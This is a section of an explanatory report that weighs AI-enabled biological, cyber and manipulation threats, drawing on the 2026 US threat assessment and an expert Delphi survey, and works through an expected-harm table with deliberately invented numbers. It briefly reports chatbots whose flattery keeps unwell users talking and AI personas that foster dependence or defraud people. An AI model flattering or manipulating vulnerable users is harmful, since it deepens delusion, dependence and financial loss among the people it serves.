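### The US intelligence assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) lists the top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

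AI's absence from that list doesn't mean that the agencies consider it harmless. The list mostly names dangers rather than the tools behind them, and a biological weapon made with AI would still be a weapon of mass destruction. The assessment also focuses on the following year, which favours threats that are already common over disasters that might happen once in a generation.

Elsewhere, the assessment calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century". Its chapter on AI is mostly about economic and military competition, especially with China, though it notes that AI could assist with weapons design and cyber operations. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the assessment leaves out disinformation. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* adds that the assessment doesn't mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese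 hacking operations against American infrastructure, and argues that these omissions understate the urgency.

The omissions are weak evidence of what the agencies believe, because a public document may leave things out because of secrecy or politics. The assessment also uses information available only up to 14 March 2026, before the summer's intrusions at American water utilities and before AI models took over the UK's best-defended simulated network.

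The House Intelligence Committee has since sounded more alarmed. Its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published at the end of August under leaders from both parties, warns that failing to imagine the dangers of AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

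Some weapons specialists worry that discussion of these threats has become too speculative. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) call current discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "fantastical" and argue that worst-case scenarios have too much influence on policy. Past attacks can't settle this disagreement, because the committee is worried about something that has never happened.

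### What experts say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 experts, doesn't rank the three threats, but it describes the evidence for each quite differently. It says that developers could not rule out AI helping novices in biology, that AI is already being used in cyberattacks, and that its use for manipulation is documented but not widespread.

The largest recent attempt at a ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

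The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

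Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1%. The gap is only 10 to 13 people, depending on how many answered the question.

These results are less useful for comparing pathogens with cyberattacks, because the study put both in one category with autonomous weapons. The 21% also covers events with fewer than a million deaths, because a cyberattack that killed nobody would count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion.

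Manipulation of vulnerable people had no category of its own. The closest match is probably "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, because "disinformation and influence" mostly concerns campaigns aimed at large numbers of people. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of the experts' concerns, or that respondents gave more weight to well-known risks outside their own field.

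The probabilities may be too high. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Saeri and colleagues say their panel's judgements broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that means they could still differ by up to a factor of ten.

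### Expected harm with invented numbers

A rare threat can cause more expected harm than a common one. This table shows how, by multiplying the number of attempts a year by their chance of success and the average harm. Every number in it is invented.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack without AI | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
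| Biological attack with AI | 0.1 | 0.3% | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Infrastructure attack without AI | 50 | 2% | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure attack with AI | 50 | 4% | 5 | 10 |

AI adds 200 expected deaths a year from biological attacks and 5 from attacks on infrastructure. A government that trusted these numbers would worry much more about biological attacks, even though they succeed about once in 3,300 years and infrastructure attacks succeed twice a year.

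Now suppose that the biological estimate is a hundred times too high:

300 ÷ 100 = 3 expected deaths a year

That is less than the 10 for infrastructure. AI's contribution in biology also falls, from 200 to 2, below the 5 it adds in infrastructure, so the order reverses on both measures. If the estimate were instead a hundred times too low, the biological figure would be 30,000.

A hundredfold error is easy to make. The real chance of success might be 0.003% instead of 0.3%, or the average attack might kill 10,000 people instead of a million. Smaller errors can also multiply into one this large. If each of the three biological inputs is five times too high, the answer is 125 times too high.

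A few years of experience would be enough to correct the infrastructure estimate, because there would be about two successful attacks a year to count. Experience would hardly help with the biology estimate. The table's numbers imply a 99.7% chance of a decade without a successful biological attack. If the estimate were a hundred times too high because the chance of success was really 0.003%, that figure would be 99.997%, so nobody could tell from a decade without a successful attack which estimate was right.

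Death tolls could also vary widely around the average of a million. Mauroni counts five deaths from the anthrax letters and 17 people who fell ill but survived. If nine in ten successful attacks were like that and the tenth killed ten million people, the average would still be about a million, almost entirely because of the tenth. Someone who thought an attack that large was impossible would put the average at five deaths, and the expected deaths with AI at 0.0015 a year.

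People who fear AI-assisted pandemics and people who find the scenarios fantastical probably disagree mainly about whether anyone could cause a pandemic on purpose. They could accept the same laboratory results and the same history of failed attacks and still reach very different estimates.

### Why manipulation fits the formula badly

It isn't clear what counts as an attempt at manipulation. The studio behind the fake dating apps could be said to have made one attempt, 4,700 (one per AI persona) or 2.36 million (one per message). Success is also hard to define, because a person may become dependent or deluded gradually, with no single moment when the attack succeeds. Deaths are a poor measure of harm that mostly consists of lost money, damaged relationships and illness.

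Even deaths alone are hard to estimate. By the earlier calculation, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in a year without any influence from it. If ChatGPT increased that number by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year, which is higher than the table's figure for either threat. An increase of 0.01% would mean about seven more. If ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused, the figure would be negative. No study has established which of these cases is closest to the truth.

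Most of those deaths would not belong in the comparison anyway, because they would involve no attacker. A government that relied on this measure could overlook a serious public health problem because nobody intended it.

### Whether manipulation is a national security matter

McCallum says Russia has had to rely on local volunteers and criminals since European and other governments expelled many of its officials, Reuters reports. A chatbot that could befriend thousands of isolated people and identify the few willing to commit sabotage would help Russia find recruits. This use has not been documented, but at least one operator has used AI for something similar, in the attempt to recruit Uyghurs in Syria.

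US intelligence agencies think a terrorist attack in the United States would most likely come from a lone attacker already living there, and teenagers were behind a significant share of plots in 2025. If one person can carry out an attack, anything that influences that person can matter to national security.

Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, thinks McCallum's speech understated this danger. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), she argues that governments have done too little to understand how children and adolescents become radicalised, and notes that MI5 has investigated a 13-year-old. But her main concern is social media algorithms, which determine what people see. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so evidence about algorithms may not apply to it.

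The case against is that most people harmed by chatbots are no danger to anyone else, and intelligence agencies can't provide much of the help they need. A pensioner who has lost her savings to a fake companion needs the police and her bank, and a user with worsening delusions needs a doctor. Involving intelligence agencies could also put people off seeking help. Focusing on foreign enemies could distract governments from regulating ordinary products whose flattery keeps unwell people talking.

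The case against involving intelligence agencies is stronger for most of the harm seen so far. It makes sense to leave fraud to the police and consumer regulators, and unsafe products to regulators and health services. Intelligence agencies should concentrate on chatbots run by hostile states or terrorist groups, and on users who may be planning attacks.

Some people will not fit into just one group. A lonely teenager may first need a counsellor and only months later start to talk about killing classmates. Health workers, schools and police therefore need to agree in advance when to share information about such a person and what help to offer before there is a crime to investigate.
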